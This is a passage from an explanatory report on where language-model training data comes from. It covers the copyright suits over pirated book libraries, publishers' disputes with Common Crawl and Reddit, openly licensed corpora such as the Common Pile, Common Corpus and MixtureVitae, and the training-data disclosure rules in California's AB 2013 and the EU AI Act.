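| June 2021 | Library Genesis (LibGen), an online library of pirated books and papers | At least 5 million |
| July 2022 | Pirate Library Mirror | At least 2 million |
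| From 2024 | Printed books that Anthropic bought and scanned | Millions |

Alsup judged each kind of copying separately. Training on the books was fair use, the exception in US copyright law for certain unlicensed copying, and so was scanning purchased books and discarding the paper. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) explains that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not fair use. *Federal judge rules it's 'fair use' for Anthropic to destroy rare books* (Emmons, 2026) quotes the judge's description of how Anthropic copied subsets of the library into various "data mixes" and kept the originals "even after deciding it would not use certain copies to train LLMs". A provenance record that starts with the training mixture would leave out that library, even though it was the part that cost Anthropic money.

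The quality of the records also affected who could claim. Alsup allowed a class action over LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror, which came with catalogues, but not over Books3, whose sparse metadata made the works harder to identify. Eligible books needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and a timely copyright registration. These rules and the removal of duplicates reduced more than seven million copies to about 482,000 works.

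Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, and agreed to destroy the files from the two pirate libraries. The settlement covers past conduct and gives no licence for future training. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case after Alsup retired, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. She rejected objections that the sum was too small (Reuters, *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit*, 2026). By then, authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the books (Associated Press, *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books*, 2026).

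The settlement produced a searchable list of eligible books that Anthropic possessed, which is more than any large developer has volunteered about its books. The list doesn't show which of these eligible books were used in a training run.

### Meta and LibGen

The Kadrey case began with Books3, but during it the plaintiffs learned that Meta had also used LibGen. Reisner's *The Unbelievable Scale of AI's Pirated-Books Problem* (2025) uses the court documents to describe how Meta's staff considered licensing and found it slow and expensive. By then LibGen had more than 7.5 million books and 81 million research papers. Meta got some of the material through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file normally also upload pieces of it to others. In January 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria let the plaintiffs add claims about this. PayAuthors, a site that tracks these cases, explains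 in *Judge lets authors amend their complaint against Meta to add claims* (2026) that an earlier reference to torrenting had indicated that Meta was not doing it.

Chhabria ruled for Meta on training in June 2025. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he found the use highly transformative, so the thirteen authors had to win decisively on harm to the market for their books, and they had offered no evidence of it. Chhabria disagreed with Alsup about the downloads. Alsup treated a pirated library as a separate use that needed its own justification, which means a developer needs to know what it did with every copy. Chhabria judged the downloading by its eventual purpose, training. No appeals court has settled this disagreement in either case. Law360 reported in *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* that the authors asked Chhabria for permission to appeal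 in June 2026.

The claims about uploading are still pending. Meta argues that uploading was "part-and-parcel" of a fair use, because BitTorrent was the more reliable way to get the data and the only way to get one collection in bulk. Van der Sar reports in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* that a magistrate judge refused to make OpenAI and Anthropic disclose how they had obtained their data.

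The evidence on these claims shows that Meta kept few records of what it downloaded or who approved it. Its witness on torrenting, James Beldock, testified in August 2026. According to PayAuthors' *Meta's torrenting witness, now public* (2026), Meta had no BitTorrent policy until 2025 and no record of who approved LibGen, and one engineer had directly downloaded about seven million LibGen files in 2023. Yet Reisner had found an internal message saying that the team had permission from "MZ", an apparent reference to the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026), Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered Meta on 19 October 2026 to name everyone who decided on the downloads and to explain how it acquired nine terabytes of pirated-library data that it later deleted.

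OpenAI's Books1 and Books2 are harder still to reconstruct, and since GPT-3's release the public has learned more about them only through a lawsuit. OpenAI told the authors suing it that it had deleted both in 2022 because it no longer used them. The plaintiffs say most of the text came from LibGen. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over internal messages about the deletion.

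### News publishers' suits

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. OpenAI had published no list of news sources, so the newspaper counted its own text in public substitutes for OpenAI's data:

- In OpenAI's published list of the top sites in WebText, nytimes.com had 333,160 entries.
- In OpenWebText2, EleutherAI's reconstruction, the Times supplied 1.23% of the addresses.
- In C4, it supplied about 100 million tokens, more than any other site except Google's patent site and Wikipedia.

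How much Times text a model trained on depends on mixture weights as well as these counts. The Times makes up only 0.06% of C4. Suppose it had the same share of GPT-3's filtered crawl, and the same share of WebText2 as of OpenWebText2. With weights of 60% for the crawl and 22% for WebText2, the Times would have supplied 0.04% of GPT-3's training tokens through the crawl and 0.27% through WebText2, or nearly a billion tokens in all. Almost nine-tenths of those would have come from WebText2, a much smaller source than the crawl. The estimate is rough, because a share of addresses is not a share of tokens and OpenAI's filter probably favoured newspapers. It does show that Reddit users' links, and the extra weight OpenAI gave them, contributed more Times text than the crawl did.

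The Mozilla Foundation notes that the Times used the amount of its text in Common Crawl as evidence and has since pressed Common Crawl to remove that text.

By 2026 both sides were arguing about whether news mattered to the models. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) reports the publishers' argument that the copying was unnecessary because the defendants' own experts admitted the models did not need news articles to generalise. If the publishers describe it fairly, the admission is interesting for anyone studying training mixtures, but it concerns news as a whole and gives no figure for what the text contributed. In response, OpenAI cites its expert's finding of 24 word-for-word copies in 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That count measures how often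 users receive copied text, not how much news was in the training data.

The publishers also argue that OpenAI designed its extraction tools to remove copyright notices. Most extraction removes similar text, as when AI2's cleaning of Dolma removed repeated bylines. The dispute is over whether the removal was deliberate concealment, and the obvious evidence would be a record, written at the time, of what the tool deleted and why.

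News publishers filed a new suit against OpenAI and Microsoft in June 2026, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft Sued for Mass Copyright Infringement by News Publisher Coalition* (Bryant, 2026). *400 newspapers sue OpenAI and Microsoft over AI* (Constantin, 2026) puts the number of local papers behind it at nearly 400. USA Today's owner sued OpenAI in October, according to Law360's *USA Today Adds To Pile Of Newspaper Suits Against OpenAI*. In the main proceeding, the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). Both sides asked Judge Sidney Stein in September 2026 to decide the fair-use question without a trial. Stein accepted 56 outside briefs on 6 November and had not ruled when *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) described the case later that month.

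### Removal requests to Common Crawl

Publishers can also ask Common Crawl to remove their pages from its archive, but Reisner reported in The Atlantic in November 2025 that the archive's content files showed no sign of modification since 2016. The Rights Alliance, which had acted against Books3, asked for the removal of Danish publishers' articles in 2024, and Common Crawl told it that about 50% had been removed. Common Crawl told another publisher, which Reisner did not name, that removal was 50%, then 70%, then 80% complete. For some publishers, Common Crawl's public search tool showed no captures although the files still held their pages.

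Reisner also reported that the archive contains millions of paywalled articles. Some news sites send the browser the full article and then run a script that hides it from non-subscribers, so a crawler that doesn't run the script gets the whole text. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon among the companies that were able to train on such articles as a result.

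Common Crawl replied the same day. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Skrenta (2025) denied lying to publishers and wrote that the crawler doesn't log in or evade restrictions. He also confirmed the main technical finding. Common Crawl can't edit its archive files after publication "without breaking their integrity", so it leaves the pages out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools. He wrote that a "no captures" result reflects how Common Crawl builds its indices, "not what is stored internally".

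The two sides agree about the files but disagree about whether publishers were misled. Skrenta's explanation is hard to reconcile with the completion percentages, because a publisher who reads that removal is 80% complete will assume that files are being deleted. Common Crawl's index is otherwise one of the best records of origin for any source, but the reply means that a page missing from the search tool may still be in the archive and in every corpus built from it.

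In June 2026 Digital Content Next, a trade body for US publishers, demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting its members' protected articles and remove those it already had. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Common Crawl keeps a public registry of sites that have opted out. The registry includes the BBC, the Guardian and the Washington Post, and one trade association's entry covers more than 900 news sites.

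### Reddit and Stack Exchange

Forums that had given their text away began to charge for it. For years the Pushshift project collected Reddit's posts and comments and released them in bulk, and most corpora with a Reddit component relied on it. Reddit cut off Pushshift's access in spring 2023, so the Reddit posts in Dolma stop in March 2023. Reddit began charging heavy users of its programming interface in July 2023, and in mid-2024 it rewrote its robots.txt to shut out crawlers without an agreement, including Common Crawl's. Google and OpenAI licensed Reddit's data in 2024. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Reddit put the total value of its data contracts at $203 million over two to three years.

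Reddit also sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that the company's bots kept visiting its site after Anthropic said it had blocked them. The complaint relies in part on a 2021 paper by Anthropic researchers that listed the sections of Reddit with the best training text. In October 2025, Reddit sued Perplexity, an AI search company, and three data-scraping firms. Reddit says it created a post that only Google's search crawler could reach, and that the contents appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours. Planting a marked text is one of the few ways a source can prove where somebody got a copy, but a site has to do it before the copying happens.

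Users' posts on Stack Exchange have an open licence, Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike, and the company used to upload a complete dump to the Internet Archive every three months. Since July 2024 it has offered the files on its own site instead, where users must log in and agree to use the dump only for projects that don't include training a language model. The company can withhold future dumps from anyone who breaks this condition, but the licence still lets recipients share the posts, and volunteers have continued to upload copies. The same text can therefore be obtained on different terms, and a provenance record that lists only "Stack Exchange dump" doesn't show which terms applied.

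### Restrictions across the crawl

The disputes with single sites are part of a broader change that *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) measured. The study combined the 2,000 largest domains in each of C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, about 3,950 after removing overlaps, with a random sample of 10,000 domains found in all three corpora. It used archived copies to track each site's robots.txt file and terms of service over time.

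Between 2023 and 2024, robots.txt files came to fully restrict more than 5% of all tokens in C4, and more than 28% of those from its most actively maintained and important sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4, so a crawler that obeyed only robots.txt would collect a lot of text whose owners had restricted its use in their terms. The higher robots.txt share among well-maintained sites suggests that they were the quickest to add restrictions, and that a crawl that obeys these restrictions will lean towards less actively maintained sites.

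These percentages describe what a new crawl would lose. The 2019 text is still in C4, and anyone who has the corpus can still train on it. Later counts show the trend continuing. A Press Gazette report that Tobitt links to found that eight in ten of the world's biggest news websites block AI training bots. Common Crawl's CCBot is among the most blocked. These later counts measure sites, not tokens, so the two figures don't show a rise from 28% to 80%.

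### Why nobody can rebuild these corpora

A builder who publishes a recipe assumes that readers can fetch the ingredients. For three of the mixtures set by hand, they no longer can, at least not lawfully or from the original host:

| Mixture | Missing source | Weight of the missing source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Books1 and Books2 | 16% |
| The Pile | Books3 | 12.07% |
| LLaMA | Books3 | Part of the 4.5% for books |

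If a builder removes source i and keeps the remaining sources in proportion, each remaining weight pⱼ becomes pⱼ / (1 − pᵢ). Without Books3, the Pile's web crawl rises from 18.11% to 20.6% and its biomedical papers from 14.40% to 16.4%. The total also shrinks by about 151 GiB, so a training run of the original length repeats everything else more often. Replacing Books3 with Project Gutenberg would shift the mix toward older writing, because the Pile's Gutenberg books all date from before 1919. The Pile's held-out test text also loses its Books3 portion, so new scores on it aren't comparable with the old ones.

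Removing a source from a deduplicated corpus can also remove text that appeared in other sources. In a corpus that keeps only one copy of each document, as Microsoft AI's does, a passage that appears both in a book collection and on a web page may survive only in the book collection. Deleting the collection then removes the passage from the corpus entirely. Rebuilding the corpus without the books would keep the web copy, so the two corpora would differ, even though both could accurately be described as "without Books3".

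Common Crawl poses the opposite problem, since its refusal to change old files makes its part of a corpus repeatable. The C4 auditors could rebuild that corpus only because the April 2019 crawl was intact. If Common Crawl had deleted the Times's articles in the meantime, the rebuilt C4 would have lost only about 0.06% of its tokens, but a larger round of removals could have changed the audit's results. The foundation could probably blank out single pages without moving the others, because its index gives each page's position in the file. The file's checksum would then change, and every earlier copy would still have the text. So far Common Crawl has kept the files and hidden the index entries, which does not fully satisfy either the publishers who want their pages removed or the researchers who need the original files to check what models learned from.

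## 2023 to 2026: corpora limited to openly licensed text

Some corpus builders have responded to the lawsuits and takedowns by using text only when they can show where it came from and that they have the right to use it. They can publish such a corpus in full and keep it online, so others can inspect it and train on the same text years later. Legal complaints have also affected models and benchmarks. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) mentions that the Dutch model GEITje went offline after complaints about its training text, and that Hugging Face removed the MATH benchmark after a copyright notice.

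Another argument for using only openly licensed text is consent. Few people who publish a web page have agreed to let anyone train a model on it, whereas an author who chooses an open licence has agreed to reuse in general, though usually without AI in mind. Paying everyone else looks impractical. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that it would cost billions of dollars even at low wage rates.

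Open text is scarcer than web text and contains many patents, court opinions, government reports and old books, but few recent novels, newspapers or blogs. Several teams have tried to measure how much training only on open text harms a model, but most of their comparisons also vary factors other than the licences.

### Which permissions count

Kandpal and colleagues use the Open Knowledge Foundation's Open Definition, under which anyone may access, use, modify and share a work for any purpose. Creative Commons licences that require only credit (CC BY), or credit and the same licence on adaptations (CC BY-SA), meet this definition, as does the MIT software licence. Licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation do not meet it. Kandpal and colleagues also accept public-domain text, which includes works whose copyright has expired, documents written by US federal employees, and anything whose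 owner has given up their rights.

A dataset can have an open licence even if the text in it doesn't. Dolma and FineWeb are both released under ODC-By, an open licence that covers only the collection. The author of each web page still holds the copyright to it.

A licence on the document itself can also be wrong. If someone uploads a television documentary they don't own and marks it CC BY, the licence has no force, but the metadata looks the same as it would for a valid licence. Kandpal and colleagues call this licence laundering. They used only sources where they were confident that the copyright holder had chosen the licence, so they rejected OpenAlex (a catalogue of scholarly papers), a set of YouTube transcripts called YouTube Commons, and a Hacker News dataset. For their own YouTube transcripts, they hand-picked over 2,000 channels that publish original material and transcribed 1.1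 million videos.

Corpus builders usually detect code licences automatically. *MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) describes the limits of this for The Stack, a large collection of code from GitHub. The Stack's builders looked for a permissive licence file at the top level of each repository, but a repository can contain a copy of somebody else's library under stricter terms.

The other problem is credit, because most permissive code licences let people copy the code only if they keep the author's notice. A corpus builder can meet this condition by storing the notice beside each file, but a model trained on the corpus can't supply the notice when it reproduces a function, because nobody can yet reliably trace a model's output to the training files behind it. KL3M, another open corpus, has stricter rules that exclude CC BY-SA text, including Wikipedia, and it consists almost entirely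 of government documents.

### The Common Pile

After Books3 went offline, EleutherAI said it was preparing a version of the Pile with only licensed documents. In June 2025 it released the Common Pile v0.1 with the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and others. The corpus contains about eight terabytes of mostly English text from 30 sources, including research papers, code, court decisions, Stack Exchange, wikis, textbooks and public-domain books. Patents, some from as early as 1782, are the second-largest source. Kandpal and colleagues included the full text of an arXiv paper only if its author had chosen an open licence, but they included every abstract because arXiv releases all abstracts without restriction.

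The team found openly licensed web pages by searching 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons markers. The search also picked up pages with one Creative Commons photograph beside an ordinary copyrighted article. The team therefore checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand and kept only those where the licence covered all the content.

To set the mixture, the team trained a small model on each large source separately and gave more weight to sources whose models scored well. They assumed the small sources were good and limited each source to about six passes in a run of one trillion tokens. MixMin, an automatic method for choosing weights, did no better. The team named the filtered and weighted mixture the Comma dataset.

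Kandpal and colleagues then trained seven 1.7-billion-parameter models, each on 28 billion tokens from a different dataset. The Comma model beat those trained on three other open corpora (the Open License Corpus, KL3M and Common Corpus) on every test. The model trained on FineWeb, an ordinary filtered web crawl, did best on most tests. Comma beat it on the academic tests MMLU and ARC but did clearly worse on three tests of everyday common sense (HellaSwag, PIQA and CommonsenseQA). Kandpal and colleagues write that Comma also did worse than the Pile model on all three, which conflicts with their statement that it beat the Pile model on all but two tests.

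The seven models had the same architecture and nearly the same training recipe, so the experiment compares the datasets fairly. It doesn't isolate the effect of licensing, because the datasets also differ in subject, age and weighting. Comma's source weights may have given it an advantage if the team scored the single-source models on the same tests. The runs were also too short to show any harm from repeating data. A model that reads a source six times in a trillion-token run would read only about a sixth of it in 28 billion tokens.

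The team's two larger models, each with 7 billion parameters, are a better test of the effect of repeating training data. The first, trained on one trillion tokens, beat models of the same size and training budget, including the original LLaMA, on more than half the benchmarks. It did much better on code but worse on HellaSwag and PIQA. The second, trained on two trillion tokens, was competitive with Llama 2 and an early DeepSeek model, even though its training data included some sources up to 16 times.

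These comparisons are weaker evidence about licensing than the small ones, because the rival models had different training recipes and tokenizers. Code made up only 4.5% of LLaMA's mixture, which could explain part of Comma's lead on code. Still, the results show that openly licensed text was enough to match good models from 2023. Qwen3 8B, which Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens, does better than both Comma models on most tests.

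### Common Corpus

Common Corpus, from the Paris company PleIAs, has 1,998,647,168,282 tokens in six collections: government, culture, science, web, code and structured data. It has at least 10 billion tokens in each of nine languages. The government collection holds more than 407 billion tokens, about a fifth of the total, and includes company filings and World Trade Organization documents.

The culture collection consists of books and newspapers, mostly from libraries and archives. It includes about two million books from the Internet Archive and 50,000 Dutch books and periodicals. Where they could, Langlais and colleagues relied on the holding library to identify works in the public domain. Otherwise they applied their own rules, based on when the author lived and when the work was published. Much of the text came from scans, so they built tools to correct OCR errors.

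Langlais and colleagues selected most of their scientific papers by the licence labels in OpenAlex, a catalogue that Kandpal and colleagues had rejected because its labels are unreliable. A wrong label puts a copyrighted paper into a corpus that people choose because it is meant to exclude such papers. Langlais and colleagues record the licence and web address for the vast majority of documents, so a cautious user can remove much of the doubtful material. Kandpal and colleagues report that the licence information is incomplete for some sources.

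Common Corpus overlaps very little with ordinary web crawls. Langlais and colleagues found that it contains less than 2% of the pages from FineWeb's 1,000 largest domains. A corpus builder could therefore add it to a crawl without the hidden duplication that OPEN-1B has.

Langlais and colleagues trained two small models on Common Corpus and report that they perform about as well as other models of their size, though those models differed in training recipe as well as data. Common Corpus did worse than Comma in the two controlled comparisons by other teams. Those teams tested in English, so some of the shortfall probably comes from Common Corpus's smaller share of English text rather than from its licences.

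### MixtureVitae

MixtureVitae, from a group that includes Ontocord and the research collective LAION, sorts its 422 billion tokens by legal risk, so that users can decide how much risk to accept. Nguyen and colleagues divide them as follows:

| Tier | Contents | Tokens (billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public-domain text; text with a clear open licence; model-written text from permissively licensed models and source material | 315.8 | 75% |
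| 2 | Collections with an open licence but an incomplete record of origin, such as The Stack; model-written text whose generator has restrictive terms or whose source material nobody can fully check | 88.6 | 21% |
| 3 | Government works and websites | 16.8 | 4% |

The tiers are useful because they show uncertainty about licensing that a single label would leave out. About 4% of the corpus is model-written text with restrictive or uncertain terms, and users can remove it while keeping the rest of Tier 2.

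Nguyen and colleagues accept model-written text in Tier 1, their lowest-risk tier, if the model and its source material have permissive licences. Kandpal and colleagues left such text out because it is unsettled whether anyone can put an open licence on the output of a model trained on unlicensed text. A model's licence doesn't show what its developer trained it on. Alibaba's Qwen3, for example, has a permissive licence but undisclosed training data. Someone who objects to unlicensed training data therefore has reason to treat much of Tier 1 as indirect use of such data.

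Some of MixtureVitae's other checks are also looser than the Common Pile's. Nguyen and colleagues took pages from about 50 sites whose terms they had read, and from a list of government domains. They then added pages that contained a phrase such as "CC-BY-SA" and dropped those with phrases such as "all rights reserved". This phrase search can let in the kind of mismarked pages that Kandpal and colleagues removed by checking domains. MixtureVitae also includes YouTube Commons, which the Common Pile team rejected.

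US federal documents are in the public domain, but other governments' websites often have no open licence. For these, Nguyen and colleagues rely on legal arguments instead of permission, citing fair use and the European exception for text and data mining. Commercial developers use the same arguments for ordinary web pages. The arguments are stronger for government announcements, which are meant for the public and have little market to harm.

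### Reasoning data and the cost of licensing

Nguyen and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 300 billion tokens from each of several corpora, using the same architecture and settings. The scores are the fraction of questions answered correctly.

| Training data | Average on general language tests | GSM8K (school mathematics) | HumanEval (code) | MBPP (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
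| MixtureVitae | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Comma (from the Common Pile) | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Common Corpus | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

FineWeb-Edu scored 0.57 on the general tests. Nguyen and colleagues reported in the 2025 version of their paper that MixtureVitae surpassed it, but changed this to "match" in the 2026 conference abstract, which fits the scores better.

The mathematics and code scores are unusually high for such a small model. They are higher than those of SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, a model of the same size that Hugging Face trained on about 11 trillion tokens and then tuned to follow instructions. But MixtureVitae differs from the other corpora in its content as well as its licences. Worked solutions, instructions and other reasoning data make up 42% of its tokens (177 billion), and ordinary web text only 8%.

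In an experiment with 100 billion tokens, the full mixture scored 0.47 on GSM8K. It scored 0.41 without the web text and 0.03 without the instruction and mathematics data, about the same as the other corpora. The instruction and mathematics data therefore accounts for nearly all of the gain. Because a builder could add the same data to a crawl, a fair test of licensing would compare the mixture with DCLM text that has this data added, but the baselines don't include it.

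Part of the gain may also come from practice on similar questions, since MixtureVitae includes GSM8K's official training questions. Nguyen and colleagues searched for 13-word overlaps with the test questions and found them in a third of MBPP's 500 problems, but scores hardly changed when they removed the overlapping questions. This makes memorisation unlikely, though an exact search misses paraphrases. Practice on problems in the same style is legitimate training, but the web-based models didn't get it.

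Comma and DCLM are the better pair for judging how much performance a model loses when its corpus is limited to openly licensed text, because neither has a large amount of added reasoning data. Comma scores 9 points lower on the general tests. That gap is substantial, but it also reflects Comma's heavy share of code and technical text, and DCLM's filter was tuned on similar tests. Comma scores much higher on code. The comparisons suggest that an openly licensed corpus weakens a small model's everyday knowledge more than its academic knowledge, and that adding data for skills that models learn poorly from web text can make up for some of this loss.

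### Apertus and sites that opted out

The Swiss developers of Apertus, a family of open models from 2025, chose a weaker rule that allows a much larger corpus. They trained on ordinary web text but removed sites that had opted out of AI crawlers by January 2025, even from older crawls. If a newspaper allowed Common Crawl's crawler in 2015 but blocked AI crawlers in 2024, its 2015 articles are removed.

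This corpus keeps pages unless their publishers have opted out, so it isn't limited to openly licensed text. Most web pages have neither an open licence nor an opt-out, and these are kept. An article whose publisher opted out can also remain as a copy on another site. Nguyen and colleagues praise the retroactive check but think the law doesn't require it. They rely on Common Crawl having obeyed robots.txt when it fetched each page.

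Excluding text that robots.txt restricts removes little text overall but a much larger share of the text from the best-maintained sites, judging by the restrictions that Longpre, Mahari and colleagues counted in C4.

Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages, far more than any of the openly licensed corpora could supply. Droste and colleagues compared its largest version, which has 70 billion parameters, with their own German-English model, Soofi S, and AI2's 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on the same tests.

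| Test | Apertus 70B | Olmo 3 32B | Soofi S |
|---|---|---|---|
| English average | 71.1 | 75.8 | 77.3 |
| German average | 79.4 | 74.7 | 85.3 |
| HellaSwag | 64.5 | 63.3 | 64.1 |
| GSM8K | 65.4 | 80.7 | 86.1 |
| HumanEval | 30.2 | 63.0 | 73.8 |

The comparison can't isolate the effect of the opt-out rule, because Apertus spreads its training over many more languages and Soofi S was trained on about 27 trillion tokens with large amounts of code and reasoning data. Even so, Apertus is far behind on mathematics and code, where the other developers had invested most, and level on HellaSwag, where the openly licensed corpora are weak. That is what one would expect if removing opted-out sites leaves most everyday prose in place. To measure the rule's effect directly, a developer would have to train the same model on the same crawl with and without the opted-out sites.

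### The shortage of recent prose

Critics object that open corpora contain little recent prose. Copyright keeps most books out of the public domain for generations after publication. When Kandpal and colleagues collected their books in late 2024, the public-domain cut-off in the United States was 1929. Much of Common Corpus's culture collection dates from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, before antibiotics and television.

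Filters can reduce the bias or make it worse. Langlais and colleagues filter their historical text for toxic language. Kandpal and colleagues remove badly scanned documents by checking how common their words are in a trillion-word modern collection, which could also penalise books with old spellings. Nguyen and colleagues drop Wikipedia's articles on films, sporting events and living people to avoid memorising personal facts, but this also removes much of the material on recent life from one of the few open sources that cover it.

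Open corpora contain recent text, but much of it is technical or official, such as research papers, regulations, code discussions and Stack Exchange answers. Kandpal and colleagues think this explains their model's low score on HellaSwag. They cite research showing that the test depends heavily on personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sports, which the Common Pile covers poorly.

Langlais and colleagues argue that old books have an advantage for style. They cite a finding that over 30% of requests in a set of a million ChatGPT conversations involved creative writing, which web text represents badly. Old novels could help a model write with more variety, but a model can't learn from them how people write dialogue now. No test in these comparisons measures story quality.

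The shortage of text also matters more as models grow. At Olmix's limit of four passes, all of Common Corpus, across every language, would supply about eight trillion tokens, while Soofi S was trained on 27 trillion. Openly licensed text is enough for small models, but developers training at the current scale have to repeat it heavily, generate more with a model, or use text without an open licence.

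### A German model and the meaning of "open"

Droste and colleagues explain how their model Soofi S, released in July 2026, fits competing definitions of "open". It meets the Open Source Initiative's definition, which lets developers call a model open source if they document the training data they can't share. Stricter proposals for a European definition require that anyone be able to redistribute every training token. By the developers' account, Soofi S fails that requirement because of a single source, Genios.

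Genios is a commercial archive of 916 German newspapers and trade publications, with 193 million articles from 2010 to 2025. It supplies recent prose that open corpora lack, but the consortium had to license it. It makes up 1.3% of the pool for the main training phase, or about 300 billion tokens. That is more than five tokens per word in the archive, so the mixture must repeat the archive's text.

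Droste and colleagues describe the other 99% as "publicly obtainable", which is much weaker than openly licensed. About half of the pool comes from Nemotron-CC, NVIDIA's collection of Common Crawl pages and rewritten versions of them. Anyone can download it, but most of the people who wrote the original pages never licensed their text for reuse. Under Kandpal and colleagues' definition, at least half of the pool would fail, not 1.3%.

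The two standards rank Genios and Nemotron-CC in opposite orders. Genios counts against the model's openness because nobody else can redistribute it, yet it is the source the consortium most clearly has permission to use. Nemotron-CC counts in favour because anyone can download it, although few of the writers agreed to its use. A builder who calls a corpus "open" may mean that others can obtain it, that others can redistribute it, or that the authors permitted its use. Only a document-by-document check like the Common Pile's is meant to establish all three.

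## 2024 to 2026: summaries of training data required by law

Commercial developers rarely share open-corpus builders' reasons for publishing their sources. Two laws from 2024, California's AB 2013 and the European Union's AI Act, now require them to publish a summary of their training data. Neither law requires a developer to publish its training mixture, and the largest developers' summaries have so far consisted mostly of general descriptions.

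### California's twelve categories

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems that developers have offered to Californians since the start of 2022, free or paid, and any update that materially changes how a system works. Systems that serve only security, aviation or federal defence purposes are exempt. Small companies and open-weight releases get no general exemption, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

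Each developer must post a "high-level summary" on its own website. Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists the twelve categories it must cover:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, which may be a range
4. the types of data points
5. whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
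6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate information about consumers
9. whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why
10. when the developer collected the data, and whether collection continues
11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

The legislature didn't define "high-level", so it's unclear whether a developer can answer the first category with "the public internet" or must name a thousand datasets. The number of data points is also open to interpretation. AI2 could report 3.15 billion data points for Olmo 3's web text by counting documents, or 4.51 trillion by counting tokens.

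AB 2013 has no exemption for trade secrets. *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) contrasts it with SB 53, another California AI law, which lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. AB 2013 also sets no penalties of its own, so the attorney general would probably have to sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both posted disclosures by mid-January 2026. Goodwin found that neither names any datasets. Both list broad categories, such as public information, data from partners, users and human evaluators, and synthetic data. OpenAI states that its datasets include "data that may be protected by copyright" and data in the public domain, as almost any collection of web pages does. Anthropic gives more detail, including that it collects public pages with a general-purpose crawler. According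 to Popular AI, OpenAI's disclosure covers all its systems at once, so a reader can't connect any of the data to a particular model.

### The European template

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including open-source models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, published on 24 July 2025. The form covers every stage of training, including those after pretraining.

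The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they released before August 2025. They must publish each summary by the day the model goes on the EU market, and update it every six months if they train the model on further data that changes the summary's contents.

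The form opens with general information, including the model's name, the latest date of data collection, the languages, and the amount of each medium. For text, the developer ticks a box for under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. The middle box covers a ten-thousandfold range, so it would include both BookCorpus, whose 985 million words probably come to slightly more than a billion tokens, and Olmo 3's pool of 9.3 trillion.

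The longest part of the form is about sources. The developer puts each one into a category, and the category determines how much detail it owes:

| Kind of data | What the developer must disclose | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each "large" one; a general description of the others | Names of smaller datasets |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has such agreements, and for which media | The licensors |
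| Other private datasets | Names, if publicly known; otherwise a general description | Names that are not public |
| Pages the developer crawled | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names | Individual pages and works |
| User data | Whether it used any, and from which products | The amount |
| Model-written text | The general-purpose models that wrote it; information about other models | The amount |
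| Anything else, such as books it scanned | A description in prose | Titles |

The Commission says the form does not require "the exact mix and composition of data sources". It set the level of detail partly to protect trade secrets. It asks for little detail on licensed data because the rights holders already know about the deal, and for more on public datasets because anyone can see what they contain.

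A public dataset is "large" if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of the same medium that the developer used, measured after filtering. LLaMA's seven sources contained about 1,263 billion tokens in total. If all of them count as public datasets, this rule would have required Meta to name only Common Crawl (68%), C4 (16%) and GitHub (8%). Books, including the disputed Books3, made up 2.2%, so a general description would have been enough. But Meta trained on the books more than twice, so they supplied 4.5% of the training tokens. The rule understates any source that a developer repeats, because it counts the data only once.

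The word "dataset" also refers to a single ready-made collection. A developer who trained on the Pile could name just the Pile. Readers could look up its 22 components only because EleutherAI had documented them.

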